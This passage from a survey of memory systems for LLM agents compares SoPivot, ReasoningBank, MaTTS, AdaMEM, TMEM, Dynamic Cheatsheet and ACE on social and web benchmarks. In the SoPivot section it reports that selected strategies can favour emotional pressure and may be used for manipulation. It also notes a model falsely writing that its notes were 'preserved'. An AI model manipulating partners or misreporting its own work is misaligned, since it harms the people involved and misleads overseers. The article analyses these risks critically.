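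*Sotopia-RL* (2025) addresses the same problem by having a GPT model read a finished conversation and score each utterance's contribution, but it uses the scores to train an agent's weights. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) is closer to SoPivot. After a failed decision, its agent tries other actions from a copy of the same state and stores the improvements as memory. This suits code and databases, which a program can copy. SoPivot, like PRINCIPLES, relies on simulated partners to try other continuations of a conversation.

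### Twelve endings for one decision

SoPivot begins with a finished conversation between two characters, both played by Qwen3.5-Flash, a small model from Alibaba. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the whole conversation and picks up to two turns where a different approach might have changed the result. It then proposes two alternatives to the agent's reply, using only what the agent could see at that moment.

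The three replies have to differ in approach as well as wording. The instructions give the example of someone asking for a loan. Mentioning a sick relative, a tuition bill or an unexpected expense counts as the same strategy because all three appeal to sympathy, while asking for advice before asking for money counts as a different one.

The program simulates four continuations of each reply. The new strategy applies only to that reply, and both characters then follow their ordinary instructions. A strategy that needs several turns of follow-through may therefore look worse than it is. Qwen3.8-Max, a larger Alibaba model, rates how fully the agent achieved its goal in each continuation, from 0 to 10.

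Write g(k, m) for the score of reply k in continuation m. The program computes the mean

μ_k = [g(k, 1) + g(k, 2) + g(k, 3) + g(k, 4)] / 4

and keeps the reply with the highest μ_k among those with at least one score of 7 or more. It keeps all exact ties. If no reply ever reaches 7, it keeps nothing.

In this invented example, the agent wants a colleague to take its Saturday shift.

| Reply | Four scores | Mean | Reaches 7? |
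|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 6, 6, 5, 6 | 5.75 | no |
| Offer to take the colleague's next Sunday shift | 8, 5, 4, 5 | 5.50 | yes |
| Explain that the agent's sister is getting married | 7, 3, 4, 4 | 4.50 | yes |

The direct request has the highest mean, but the threshold excludes it, so the program keeps the offer to swap shifts. The aim is to favour replies that have achieved the goal over replies that reliably fall short.

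In one case from the real data, an agent wanted its roommate to promise to water the plants every day. When the agent proposed checking the soil first, the roommate partly cooperated. When it appealed to friendship and trust, the roommate resisted in some continuations but agreed to everything in one, and the program kept the appeal. The threshold can therefore favour emotional pressure that occasionally gets full agreement over a compromise that usually gets partial agreement.

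The threshold overruled the highest mean in only three of 335 comparisons, and 857 of the 1,005 replies passed it. Averaging only four continuations per reply is a bigger worry. Suppose three replies are equally good and scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each mean then has a standard error of 1 point, and the highest of the three will on average be about 0.85 points too high by luck. In 152 of the 309 comparisons that produced a winner, the winner did no better than the agent's original reply.

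A small follow-up suggests that luck alone does not explain the selected strategies' success. Gong and colleagues returned to eleven of the decision points, gave the agent the stored strategy for one reply, and generated new continuations. The average goal score was 9.42 with the strategy and 8.48 without it. The tested strategies were already in the memory and had matched other entries there, so the average entry may help less.

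### What an entry may contain

An entry has three parts: a condition for using the strategy, the move itself, and the change it should bring about in the conversation. In the paper's example, two people are dividing some books and hats, and one says she cares most about the hats. The condition is that the two have stated different priorities. The move is to claim the books while offering her the hats, which should turn vague bargaining into a concrete proposal.

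The condition may mention only things the agent could see before it replied. The model that writes the entry is shown how the conversation continued, so without this rule it might write "when your partner secretly prefers the hats". An agent could never check that condition, and might start guessing at its partner's preferences. The rule also keeps future dialogue, scores and the judge's reasoning out of the text. One reviewing call is given only the earlier context and must support each claim with an exact quotation, and another checks that the entry describes the chosen move. The reviewers still rejected 131 of the 309 drafts after up to two repairs. Evidently, models have difficulty describing a situation without drawing on its outcome.

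The surviving drafts produced 272 situated entries, each tied to the kind of situation it came from. A model also looks for situated entries that address the same dilemma with the same kind of move, and merges them into a general entry without the particulars. For example, the general entry describes the reciprocal trade without mentioning books or hats.

Each general entry then has to pass a replay test. The program reruns the conversations behind the entry from the beginning, three times with the entry and three times without any memory. It admits the entry if the average goal score with it is at least as high as the average without memory. Thirty-four entries passed. The test is easy to pass, since an entry with no effect would pass at least half the time. It also uses the scenarios that produced the entry, so it gives little evidence about how the entry would perform in new ones.

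### One retrieval per conversation

SoPivot searches its frozen memory once, before the agent says anything. It uses embeddings to compare the entries with the agent's view of the scenario, its character and its goal. DeepSeek then checks which entries apply, and the agent receives up to five situated and three general ones, which stay in its context throughout the conversation. The agent is instructed to treat them as optional guidance and not to assume that a condition holds until the dialogue shows it.

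The check allows for things that haven't come up yet, so an entry about answering a friend's worries about time can be worth having for a conversation about an invitation, even if nobody has mentioned time. Fetching several entries at once also makes up for some of what a single search misses. In the earlier example of the patient who dreaded Friday's meeting, the two entries nearest to her first message already included the one she needed later.

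A single retrieval takes less computation than PRINCIPLES' search and rewriting at every turn. It is also easier to supervise, because a developer can read all the advice before the conversation starts, in the words the agent will see. But the agent gets no new advice if the conversation goes in an unexpected direction.

How much the timing of retrieval matters seems to depend on how much the opening of a task reveals. In *AdaMEM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Without memory, the agent scored 71.4 out of 100. Agents that retrieved once, at the homepage, scored lower, with 68.6 for written strategies and 65.4 for a whole past trajectory. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the homepage, which gives the search almost nothing to match. Their own agent, which could request a new strategy in the middle of a task, scored 74.2.

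However, agents are not very good at knowing when they need new advice. On household tasks in ALFWorld, the same researchers' agent succeeded 54.0% of the time when it chose when to refresh its strategy, and 65.5% when the program forced a refresh at every step. With forced refreshes, it used nearly three times as many tokens per step as an agent without memory. One agent searched seventeen cabinets and seven drawers for a butter knife and still judged that its plan didn't need to change.

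In coding, however, there was little sign that later retrieval helped much. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a short summary of a related bug fix at the start. The agent received the detailed edits only after failing a test, and the program removed them after one exposure. It fixed 27.6% of bugs, against 26.9% with the summary alone and 24.9% without memory, differences that could be due to chance. A bug report and a SOTOPIA scenario both describe the problem at the start, so a single retrieval is a reasonable choice for SoPivot. It would be riskier in emotional support, where the first message may be as vague as "I feel awful". Gong and colleagues didn't test both retrieval schedules with the same memory, which would have settled the question for their own system.

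### The comparison on SOTOPIA

The main test uses a benchmark from *SOTOPIA* (2023), in which two characters, each with their own goals, negotiate, cooperate or compete. Gong and colleagues took 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters each and tested the agent in both roles, for a total of 900 configurations. Fourteen of the scenarios form a hard subset. The practice conversations used 170 other scenarios from the collection in *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). Qwen3.5-Flash played both characters, but only the tested character had a memory. Two judges, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the finished conversations.

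The methods compared with SoPivot include ReasoningBank, MaTTS and ACE. In ReasoningBank, an agent judges its own work and then writes lessons from it. MaTTS extends ReasoningBank by comparing several attempts at the same task, and ACE maintains an edited playbook. There are also two simpler methods. In one, a model writes advice from the opening situation alone, and in the other, it summarises a finished conversation. The table gives goal scores out of 10.

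| Method | All, Qwen judge | Hard, Qwen judge | All, DeepSeek judge | Hard, DeepSeek judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.624 | 5.060 | 6.341 | 4.393 |
| Dialogue summary | 6.595 | 5.102 | 6.280 | 4.367 |
| Direct advice | 6.657 | 4.905 | 6.340 | 4.317 |
| ReasoningBank | 6.704 | 4.993 | 6.358 | 4.271 |
| MaTTS | 6.942 | 5.452 | 6.448 | 4.652 |
| ACE | 6.883 | 5.174 | 6.498 | 4.495 |
| PRINCIPLES | 5.727 | 4.243 | 5.982 | 4.324 |
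| SoPivot | 7.220 | 5.399 | 6.822 | 4.986 |

Under the Qwen judge, SoPivot scores 0.596 points higher than an agent with no memory. It leads MaTTS by 0.278, ACE by 0.337, ReasoningBank by 0.516, direct advice by 0.563, dialogue summaries by 0.625 and PRINCIPLES by 1.493. On the hard subset, the Qwen judge scores MaTTS 0.053 higher than SoPivot, but the DeepSeek judge scores SoPivot 0.334 higher. We can't tell from the hard subset which of the two is better, because it has only fourteen scenarios and the results have no error bars.

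SoPivot leads direct advice and summaries partly because those two methods supplied memory less often. Every static method could return nothing if no entry seemed to apply, and the agent's score then came from the conversation without memory. Direct advice supplied memory in only 177 of the 900 configurations and summaries in 198, so neither could change the average much. SoPivot supplied it in 751, MaTTS in 727 and ACE in 532. Dividing each gain by the share of configurations with memory gives about 0.71 points for SoPivot, 0.44 for ACE and 0.39 for MaTTS. SoPivot still leads after this correction, which is rough because the methods covered different conversations.

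The researchers also had to adapt the competing methods. Most of them could supply at most three entries, while SoPivot could supply up to eight. ACE normally keeps its whole playbook in the prompt, but here the program fetched single entries from it. The ranking is therefore better evidence about these adapted versions than about the original designs.

PRINCIPLES did worse than no memory, which is surprising after its good results in emotional support. Its believability score fell from 7.374 to 4.131 out of 10, though it kept secrets better than any other method. The agent may have repeated itself or said very little, which could explain both results, but Gong and colleagues don't investigate the cause. PRINCIPLES was the only method that retrieved and rewrote advice at every turn, and it used the small Qwen model for the rewriting, whereas Kim and colleagues had used GPT-4o, so the result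 can't show that retrieval at every turn is a mistake in general.

As with PRINCIPLES, the same model judged the practice conversations and graded the test, in this case Qwen3.8-Max. With DeepSeek as the judge, the gain was 0.481, about four-fifths as large, which suggests that most of the improvement doesn't depend on using one particular judge. But both judges are language models, and Wang and colleagues found that such judges overrated agents trained for social interaction. No person took part in SoPivot's tests.

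The memory also comes with a sentence telling the agent to keep the interaction natural, attentive to the relationship, informative, discreet, socially appropriate and materially fair. SOTOPIA's judges score nearly the same qualities alongside the goal, and the agent without memory doesn't get this sentence. Part of SoPivot's improvement on those qualities could therefore come from the sentence itself, and the researchers report no test of it without the memory entries.

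The same frozen memory also helped a little on the benchmark from *AgentSense* (2024), which builds its scenes from scripts and measures both goal completion and how well agents infer private information. Over 1,460 configurations, the agent achieved 89.00% of its goals with SoPivot, 87.60% with MaTTS and 87.05% without memory, which left little room for improvement. When the characters judged whether the agent had succeeded, MaTTS scored slightly higher than SoPivot.

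### How much the simulated endings contribute

Gong and colleagues rebuilt the memory without simulating any continuations. DeepSeek saw the same three replies at each decision point and chose the one it thought best. This version scored 6.937 under the Qwen judge, achieving just over half of SoPivot's gain and about the same gain as MaTTS. The 4,020 simulated continuations account for the other 0.283 points, which is a useful addition, but a developer on a small budget might reasonably skip them. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare the methods using equal amounts of compute.

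The general entries matter more than the situated ones. The agent scored 7.131 with only the 34 general entries and 6.891 with only the 272 situated entries. By this measure, most of the benefit comes from a collection short enough to read in one sitting. The DeepSeek judge gave the same conversations 6.513 and 6.363, both far below the full system's 6.822. Both judges gave higher scores to the general entries alone than to the situated entries alone, but their scores differ on how much the situated entries add.

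At the original decision points, situated advice instead scored higher than general advice, 9.42 to 9.19, though a difference that small could be chance. Details may plausibly help in the situation they came from and get in the way elsewhere.

The selection rule depends only on the agent's own goal, so nothing in it protects the partner. In the tests, the relationship score rose from 0.895 to 1.629 on a scale from −5 to 5, so the agent was not generally achieving its goal by damaging relationships. But Gong and colleagues warn that people could use such strategies to manipulate others, and that using them with real people would require further assessment of privacy, consent and both sides' interests.

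### METRO: strategies from human transcripts

METRO, a system by Yang and colleagues, learns from human transcripts of 1,017 charity conversations and 6,682 haggling conversations. It computes an embedding of each conversation up to each turn and groups similar ones. One group might contain all the moments when a seller has just refused to lower the price. For each group, METRO builds a tree showing which moves followed and how often they led to success. At every turn of a new conversation, it finds the nearest group and gives the agent short rules for the next reply and one promising sequence of moves.

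Some sequences occur only once or twice, so METRO doesn't rely on their raw success rates. It includes the lower end of a confidence interval in each score, the Wilson lower bound:

(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of successes, n the number of conversations, and z = 1.96. Two successes out of two give 0.34, while forty out of fifty give 0.67, so the program ranks the well-tested sequence higher. One success out of four, which is enough to pass the threshold in SoPivot, gives only 0.05.

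METRO's evidence comes from real people, but it shows cause and effect less reliably than SoPivot's. If persuaders tend to propose a specific sum to people who already seem willing, that move will look effective even if it does nothing. Grouping similar moments only reduces this problem, because two conversations can look alike and still involve different people. SoPivot avoids it by trying different replies at the same point in a conversation, though only with a simulated partner.

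The transcripts' quality matters too. Yang and colleagues call them expert dialogues, but concede that the participants were probably ordinary users rather than professional negotiators. They built separate memories from 500 good haggling conversations, 500 poor ones, and 500 written by GPT-5. The agent struck a deal in 44.0% of cases with the memory from good conversations, 31.5% with the one from poor conversations, and 50.0% with the one from GPT-5's. With 200 simulated sellers, the gap between good and poor transcripts is probably real, while GPT-5's lead over the good human ones could be luck. The sellers were also language models, so GPT-5's conversations may simply have resembled theirs more closely.

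## ReasoningBank: lessons an agent writes after judging its own work

PRINCIPLES and SoPivot draw their lessons from simulated conversations, which a program can rewind and score repeatedly. An agent working through a queue of tasks on websites usually gets one attempt at each, and nobody tells it whether its answer was right. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the agent therefore judges its own attempts. The agent's memory starts empty and grows after every task, including those it judges to be failures.

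### The live loop

When a task arrives, the program computes an embedding of the request and searches all earlier requests for the one with the most similar embedding. It then copies the entries from that earlier task into the agent's instructions. Each entry has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The agent gets the title and the advice, and before every action it must discuss whether to use each entry.

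After the task, the same model acts as judge. It reads the request, the agent's actions, the final web page and the agent's answer, and outputs "success" or "failure" without seeing a correct answer. Its instructions mention some typical mistakes. For example, an agent that lists a shop's top search terms without first sorting them by number of searches has probably failed. The model then writes up to three entries about why the attempt worked or, if it failed, what went wrong and how to prevent it. The program adds the new entries to the memory and never merges, corrects or deletes any. It also keeps a record of each attempt, so a person can trace a lesson back to the task that produced it.

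In one test task, an agent had to find the date of the user's first purchase in an online shop. The agent without memory opened a table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. The agent with memory had a stored hint that led it to the full order history, where it found the right date. In another task, buying the best-rated men's shoes, a hint about filtering by category reduced the number of steps from 29 to 10.

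Because the search compares requests rather than lessons, it can miss useful advice. A lesson about checking every page of an order history would also help an agent count forum posts, but the program may never fetch it because the two requests look quite different.

Ouyang and colleagues trace one entry, titled "User-Specific Information Navigation", through four versions. The first is a simple procedure for finding the navigation links that lead to the user's information. The second adds a check that the agent has the right identifiers. The third is advice to use the site's search and filters to make sure that nothing is missing before answering. The last is an instruction to compare the findings with the task's requirements and reconsider the options. Lessons from failures can be more specific. Yan and Lee (2026), in *ReasoningBank*, a blog post about the system, give the example of checking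 which page is open before loading more results, to avoid scrolling forever.

The researchers describe the four versions as a single entry that matures. However, the program only adds entries, so the later versions must be new entries, and the early ones are still in the memory. An agent whose request resembles an early task may well get the early version. The example is also one hand-picked case, so it's hard to know how often lessons improve this way.

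### Results on websites and code

The main test used 684 WebArena tasks on shopping, shop administration, software development and forum sites. The researchers compared ReasoningBank with Agent Workflow Memory and with Synapse, which shows the agent a whole past trajectory. All three used the same retrieval and storage, so they differed mostly in what they wrote down. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of steps.

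| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% (9.7) | 46.7% (8.8) | 41.7% (8.0) |
| Synapse | 42.1% (9.2) | 47.7% (8.5) | 42.6% (7.9) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.1% (9.0) | 47.6% (8.7) | 40.8% (8.9) |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8% (8.3) | 53.9% (7.4) | 46.3% (7.3) |
| ReasoningBank with MaTTS | 51.8% (7.9) | 56.3% (7.1) | 48.8% (7.2) |

With 684 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about two points. The Gemini models' gains of 8.3 and 7.2 points over no memory are therefore unlikely to be luck, but Claude's gain of 4.6 points is less certain. All three models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Agent Workflow Memory beat the best earlier system by twelve points in its own paper, but here it gained at most 3.6 points over no memory and slightly lowered Claude's success rate. Perhaps newer models can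 already perform most of the routines it records.

Ouyang and colleagues also argue that their lessons transfer well between websites. They base this on tasks that span several sites, where ReasoningBank beat the best competing method by 4.6 points on average. But there were only 29 such tasks, so that gain amounts to one extra success with Flash, two with Pro and one with Claude, which is far too few to support the claim.

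Mind2Web gives better evidence of transfer. It compares an agent's steps with those of a human demonstration, and 912 of its tasks test the agent on unfamiliar kinds of website. On these tasks, the memory raised the share of correct steps from 31.9% to 36.6% with Flash and from 35.0% to 38.1% with Pro. Few of these improvements led to a finished task. Flash got every step right in 1.6% of the tasks with the memory and in 1.0% without it.

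SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix reported bugs in real software projects. ReasoningBank raised the share of bugs fixed from 34.2% to 38.8% with Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Pro. Storing raw trajectories instead gave 35.4% with Flash and 53.4% with Pro. With ReasoningBank, the agent also needed 2.8 fewer steps per bug with Flash and 1.3 fewer with Pro.

These shorter attempts partly offset the extra tokens the memory requires. Judging and extraction used about 3,700 tokens per WebArena task, but the agent saved about 1,500 tokens while acting, and the total rose by only 4.3%. In the shopping tasks, the average successful attempt fell from 6.8 steps to 4.7, and the average failed attempt from 8.7 to 7.3. The researchers conclude that the memory helps the agent follow a good path and doesn't merely end failed attempts sooner. That is plausible, but the agents with and without memory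 succeeded at partly different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

Learning from failures helped less than the paper's emphasis suggests. On the 187 shopping tasks, Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both. Lessons from failures therefore added about three points of the eleven-point gain, or six tasks, which could be chance. How the agent uses failures seems to matter, since adding failed attempts to Agent Workflow Memory, which has no separate instructions for analysing them, lowered its success rate from 44.4% to 42.2%.

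### Why more advice can hurt

By default, the agent gets the entries from one earlier task. When Ouyang and colleagues gave it entries from more tasks, it did worse.

| Earlier tasks retrieved | Shopping success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39.0% |
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 2 | 46.0% |
| 3 | 45.5% |
| 4 | 44.4% |

Each earlier task contributes up to three entries, so the comparison is between at most three entries and at most twelve. The fall from 49.7% to 44.4% is a difference of ten tasks out of 187. That could be luck on its own, but the steady decline makes a real effect more likely.

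The researchers suggest that extra entries introduce conflicts or noise. The second-best match is less similar to the current task than the best one, and a live memory has few experiences to choose from early on. WebArena also generates its tasks from templates, with only a few tasks per template, so the nearest earlier task may be almost identical except for the product, while the fourth nearest is probably a different kind of task. The agent also has to discuss every entry before every action, so with twelve entries it may spend more of its reasoning on old advice than on the current page.

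More advice doesn't always hurt, however. In their tests of AdaMEM, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of ReasoningBank on the household tasks of ALFWorld, and its success rate rose by 9.5 points as they increased the number of retrieved experiences from one to sixteen. The frozen memory drew on 1,596 successful trajectories covering only six types of task, so even the sixteenth match was probably relevant. In PRINCIPLES, too, the best number of entries differed between datasets. It therefore makes sense for a program to fetch only entries above a minimum relevance, even if it sometimes fetches none. Choosing that minimum takes some testing.

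### MaTTS: learning from several attempts

MaTTS, short for memory-aware test-time scaling, uses more computation on each task so that the agent learns more from it. In the parallel version, the agent attempts the same task several times. The model then compares the attempts with one another to find what the good ones have in common and where the others went wrong, and writes up to five entries. This comparison doesn't rely on a success-or-failure verdict for each attempt. In the sequential version, the agent makes one attempt and rechecks it several times, and the model also learns from the corrections.

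With five parallel attempts at each shopping task, Flash's success rate rose from 49.7% to 55.1%. Better memory accounted for 3.3 points of that gain, since a randomly chosen attempt succeeded 53.0% of the time. The other 2.1 points came from having the model pick the best of the five attempts. Without memory, the same procedure raised success only from 39.0% to 42.2%. The sequential version reached 54.5% after five rounds of rechecking.

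The evidence for the comparison step is weaker. When the model extracted lessons from each of the five attempts separately, the agent still completed 52.4% of the tasks, only five tasks fewer than with MaTTS. Across all of WebArena, adding MaTTS to ReasoningBank raised the score by 2.4 to 3.0 points, but the agent had to do roughly five times as much work. MaTTS also outperformed ReasoningBank in the social conversations on which Gong and colleagues tested both methods.

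At least one of the five attempts succeeded in 62.1% of the shopping tasks, but the attempt the model picked succeeded in only 55.1%. In about one task in fourteen, the model picked a failed attempt when a successful one was available. A developer also can't repeat every task five times, because outside a simulation like WebArena's shop, five attempts to buy shoes could result in five orders.

### When the judge is wrong

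Ouyang and colleagues found that the judge's verdicts on the shopping tasks matched the benchmark's own scoring in 72.7% of cases. If half of all attempts succeed and the judge errs equally often on successes and failures, more than a quarter of the attempts it labels as successes are failures, and the model writes entries explaining why they worked. The benchmark's scoring may be wrong in some of the disagreements. *AgentRewardBench*, a collection of 1,302 web-agent trajectories reviewed by experts, shows that scoring by fixed rules often misses real successes. It also shows that no single model was the best judge in all of its settings.

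To test how much these errors matter, the researchers replaced the judge with a simulated one that flipped a share of the correct labels at random. Success rates were similar when the labels were 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, and highest when all of them were correct. The researchers conclude that ReasoningBank is robust to a noisy judge, and Yan and Lee repeat this in their blog post.

This tolerance for wrong labels helps anyone who can't afford human judges, and it has plausible explanations. The model reads the whole trajectory before it writes an entry, so it may identify sound habits in a failed attempt or a clumsy step in a successful one. Advice such as "use the filters" is also decent whether the attempt was judged a success or a failure. But if labels that are wrong 30% of the time do hardly any damage, the labels may not be contributing much.

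A real judge's errors also follow a pattern, because the agent and the judge are the same model and are likely to share blind spots. Suppose the judge had accepted the date from the recent-orders table as the user's first purchase. The model would have written an entry recommending that table. On the next similar request, the agent would have retrieved the entry and repeated the mistake. The judge would probably have accepted it again, and the model would then have written a second entry with the same bad advice. Random flips rarely produce this loop, because the next similar attempt will probably get a correct label.

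The test was also short. An agent that adds up to three entries per task has at most 561 after 187 shopping tasks, and nobody knows how the memory behaves with a hundred times as many. Old entries would go out of date as websites change, and the program has no way to remove them. Ouyang and colleagues suggest future work on merging and forgetting entries, stronger judges, and human feedback. Even with a perfect judge of success, an agent can complete a task by harmful means and store the method as a good lesson.

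### AdaMEM: a new strategy for each situation

ReasoningBank writes a lesson once and reuses it, whereas AdaMEM, by Zhang and colleagues, stores whole trajectories and has the agent write a strategy only when it needs one. For every step of a successful trajectory, the program saves the situation, the action and everything that followed, indexed by an embedding of the situation. This lets it find past experiences that match the agent's situation partway through a task. The model reads the retrieved experiences and writes one to three pieces of advice for the current situation. The agent follows this advice until it requests new advice, and then the program discards the old.

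The table gives success rates on ALFWorld tasks in rooms the agent hadn't seen, and on HotPotQA questions that required repeated searching. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

| Memory | ALFWorld, new rooms | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 39.7% |
| ReasoningBank | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Synapse | 52.2% | 40.4% |
| AdaMEM | 58.2% | 41.1% |

On ALFWorld, AdaMEM's lead of six points is larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.9 points for AdaMEM and 0.7 for Synapse. The HotPotQA differences are too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues also put ReasoningBank at a disadvantage by freezing its memory and building it from successes alone. They left failures out of every memory because, they argue, models tend to draw overly broad or contradictory lessons from them. Ouyang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, but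 the evidence on both sides is weak.

Another experiment tested whether the agent needs the stored trajectories or could just write itself a strategy at each step. In familiar rooms, success fell from 65.5% with forced refreshes to 59.3% with trajectories alone and 34.8% with strategies alone. An agent without any memory reached 45.2%, so an agent's written advice can be worse than none when it has no record of success to draw on. In one failure, the agent tried to move a knife to a side table before walking over to the table, so the command did nothing. The agent concluded that "move" was the wrong word and advised itself to use "put", which the simulation doesn't accept.

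AdaMEM's flexibility requires more computation and reduces oversight. It used about 90,000 tokens per household task, compared with 81,000 for ReasoningBank and 77,000 without memory. A bad strategy can't spread to later tasks because the program discards it, but nobody can review the advice before the agent acts on it. Developers can review only the long stored trajectories beforehand and the log afterwards.

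Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to write better strategies. They trained it only on strategies where the task succeeded and the agent's next action differed from the one it had proposed without the strategy. This raised success on ALFWorld from 54.5% to 59.8%. On WebShop, training on strategies from all successful tasks lowered the score from 76.1 to 73.9, while the stricter selection raised it by 1.3 points. Checking for a changed action is only a rough test of whether the strategy influenced the agent, because the model picks its words partly at random and its two proposals can differ anyway.

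### TMEM: writing experience into the weights

An agent can also store what it learns from experience in its weights. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, built a system called TMEM that does this in the middle of a task. When the context grows past a set length, the agent writes question-and-answer pairs about what it has seen so far. TMEM briefly trains the model on these pairs and then clears the context, and the agent continues the task with slightly different weights.

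The training leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. This technique is known as LoRA. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. TMEM gives B six columns, so B has only 24,000. The program keeps A fixed and trains B, which starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.

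With A fixed, the correction can respond to only six directions in the input. TMEM uses the six to which W responds most strongly. Ren and colleagues prove that this choice is at least as good on average as six random directions, provided that the ideal correction has at least 6/4,000 of its squared size in those six. They assume this condition without proving it, but it is easy to meet. Using these six directions raised the score on one benchmark from 38.54 to 41.24.

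In the notation used earlier, text memory gives π_θ(a | s, R(M, s)), while TMEM gives π_(θ+Δ)(a | s), where Δ is all the corrections combined. Text in the context is equivalent to a temporary weight change, whereas TMEM's correction is the same for every token and lasts for the rest of the task.

Ren and colleagues compared TMEM with two kinds of text memory, one that keeps rewriting a summary and one that retrieves stored notes. LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S consist of questions about very long chat histories. The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, with a maximum of 100.

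| Memory | LoCoMo, 4B model | LoCoMo, 8B model | LongMemEval-S, 4B model | LongMemEval-S, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.33 | 18.48 | 5.30 | 3.50 |
| Summary | 20.74 | 24.26 | 36.45 | 31.66 |
| Retrieved notes | 25.66 | 20.92 | 29.22 | 28.99 |
| TMEM | 25.72 | 26.75 | 41.24 | 41.87 |

TMEM scored highest in all four columns, with a large ten-point lead in the last, but it isn't clear that training the weights is the reason. When Ren and colleagues trained the 4B model on free-form summaries instead of question-and-answer pairs, it scored 35.44 on LongMemEval-S, slightly less than the agent that kept a summary in its context. On LoCoMo, training on summaries beat keeping them in context, by 24.86 to 20.74. Question-and-answer pairs resemble the test, and the agent also knew the test question while choosing what to write down. The fairest comparison would put the same pairs into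 the context as text, but the researchers don't report that result.

These are also mostly tests of memory for facts. CL-Bench comes closer to testing strategy, since its tasks require a model to apply rules and procedures it has just read. On 289 of these tasks, chosen because a larger model could solve them at least in part, the 8B model scored 33.91% with TMEM and 32.18% both with a summary and with no memory, a difference of five tasks. On the full benchmark, the scores were 5.16% and 4.90%. No one has compared TMEM with ReasoningBank or a similar strategy memory, so it remains unclear whether strategies are better stored in weights.

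TMEM needs moderate computing resources. On LongMemEval-S, it took 6.55 seconds per conversation, compared with 5.12 for the summary and 15.33 for retrieved notes, though it used nearly twice as much graphics memory as either. The loss of control is a bigger drawback. A developer can discard the whole correction, and can read the question-and-answer pairs if the program saves them. But nobody can delete a single lesson from B, or tell from the pairs how the training has changed the model's behaviour on other subjects. The correction also works only with the model that produced it, whereas written lessons can help a different model. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemma, a Google model, the ReasoningBank entries that a Qwen model had written, Gemma's success rate on familiar ALFWorld rooms rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

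## ACE: a playbook kept whole in the prompt and edited

A search like ReasoningBank's can miss relevant memories. A developer can avoid this by giving the agent the whole memory every time, as one document that grows with experience. In the notation used earlier, R(M, s) = M. The situation s no longer affects which memories the agent reads, so the quality of the memory depends almost entirely on the update rule U, which can either rewrite the document or add to it.

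### Dynamic Cheatsheet and its full rewrites

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) lets a model keep such a document while it works through a series of exam questions and puzzles. The model reads its notes and answers a question. A second call to the same model then takes the notes, the question and the answer, and rewrites the notes in full. Nobody tells the model whether its answer was right. Another version of the system first looks up the three most similar earlier questions, which the model uses to revise its notes before it answers.

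The best result came from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt, 19% with the system's instructions but no notes, and 99% with notes. Early on, it had written a short program that tries every combination, which it saved and reused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and only improved from 12% to 14%. On the thirty questions of a 2024 mathematics exam, Claude went from seven correct answers to fifteen, but the instructions alone brought it to eleven. Smaller models gained less, which the researchers attribute partly to these models having few correct solutions to store.

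The weak point is the rewriting, because the model has to copy out every old lesson after each question to keep it, and models are better at reading long texts than at writing them. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that instead of copying the previous content, the model sometimes just wrote that it was preserved. If the program stores that remark as the new memory, the old content is lost.

### From 18,282 tokens to 122

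Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded an extreme case in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps, such as a music player and a payment service. After sixty updates, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. The researchers call this context collapse. This is a single case, and they don't report how often it happens.

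Detail can also disappear slowly. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving a hundred rewrites. The model works from the latest version, so it can't restore what an earlier rewrite dropped. Exceptions to rules are probably lost most often, because they seldom matter for the latest task and a rule reads more smoothly without them.

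*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen even when every lesson comes from a correct solution. The paper used ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all nineteen puzzles in one set without a memory. It then went through the set repeatedly, updating a memory after each puzzle with the correct solutions in front of it. By the tenth round it solved only ten of the nineteen. It still solved every puzzle when it instead summarised all the solutions at once, so the solutions themselves were not the problem. In ten repetitions on a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% to 38.5%.

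### Three roles and a list of entries

ACE, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues built in response, keeps its memory as a list of entries called the playbook and never requires a model to reproduce the document. Each entry has an identifier, a piece of advice, and counts of how often the entry helped or harmed. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) prints an entry tagged helpful 166 times and harmful zero times. The advice is to take identifiers, such as a track's number, from the output of earlier commands and never to assume them.

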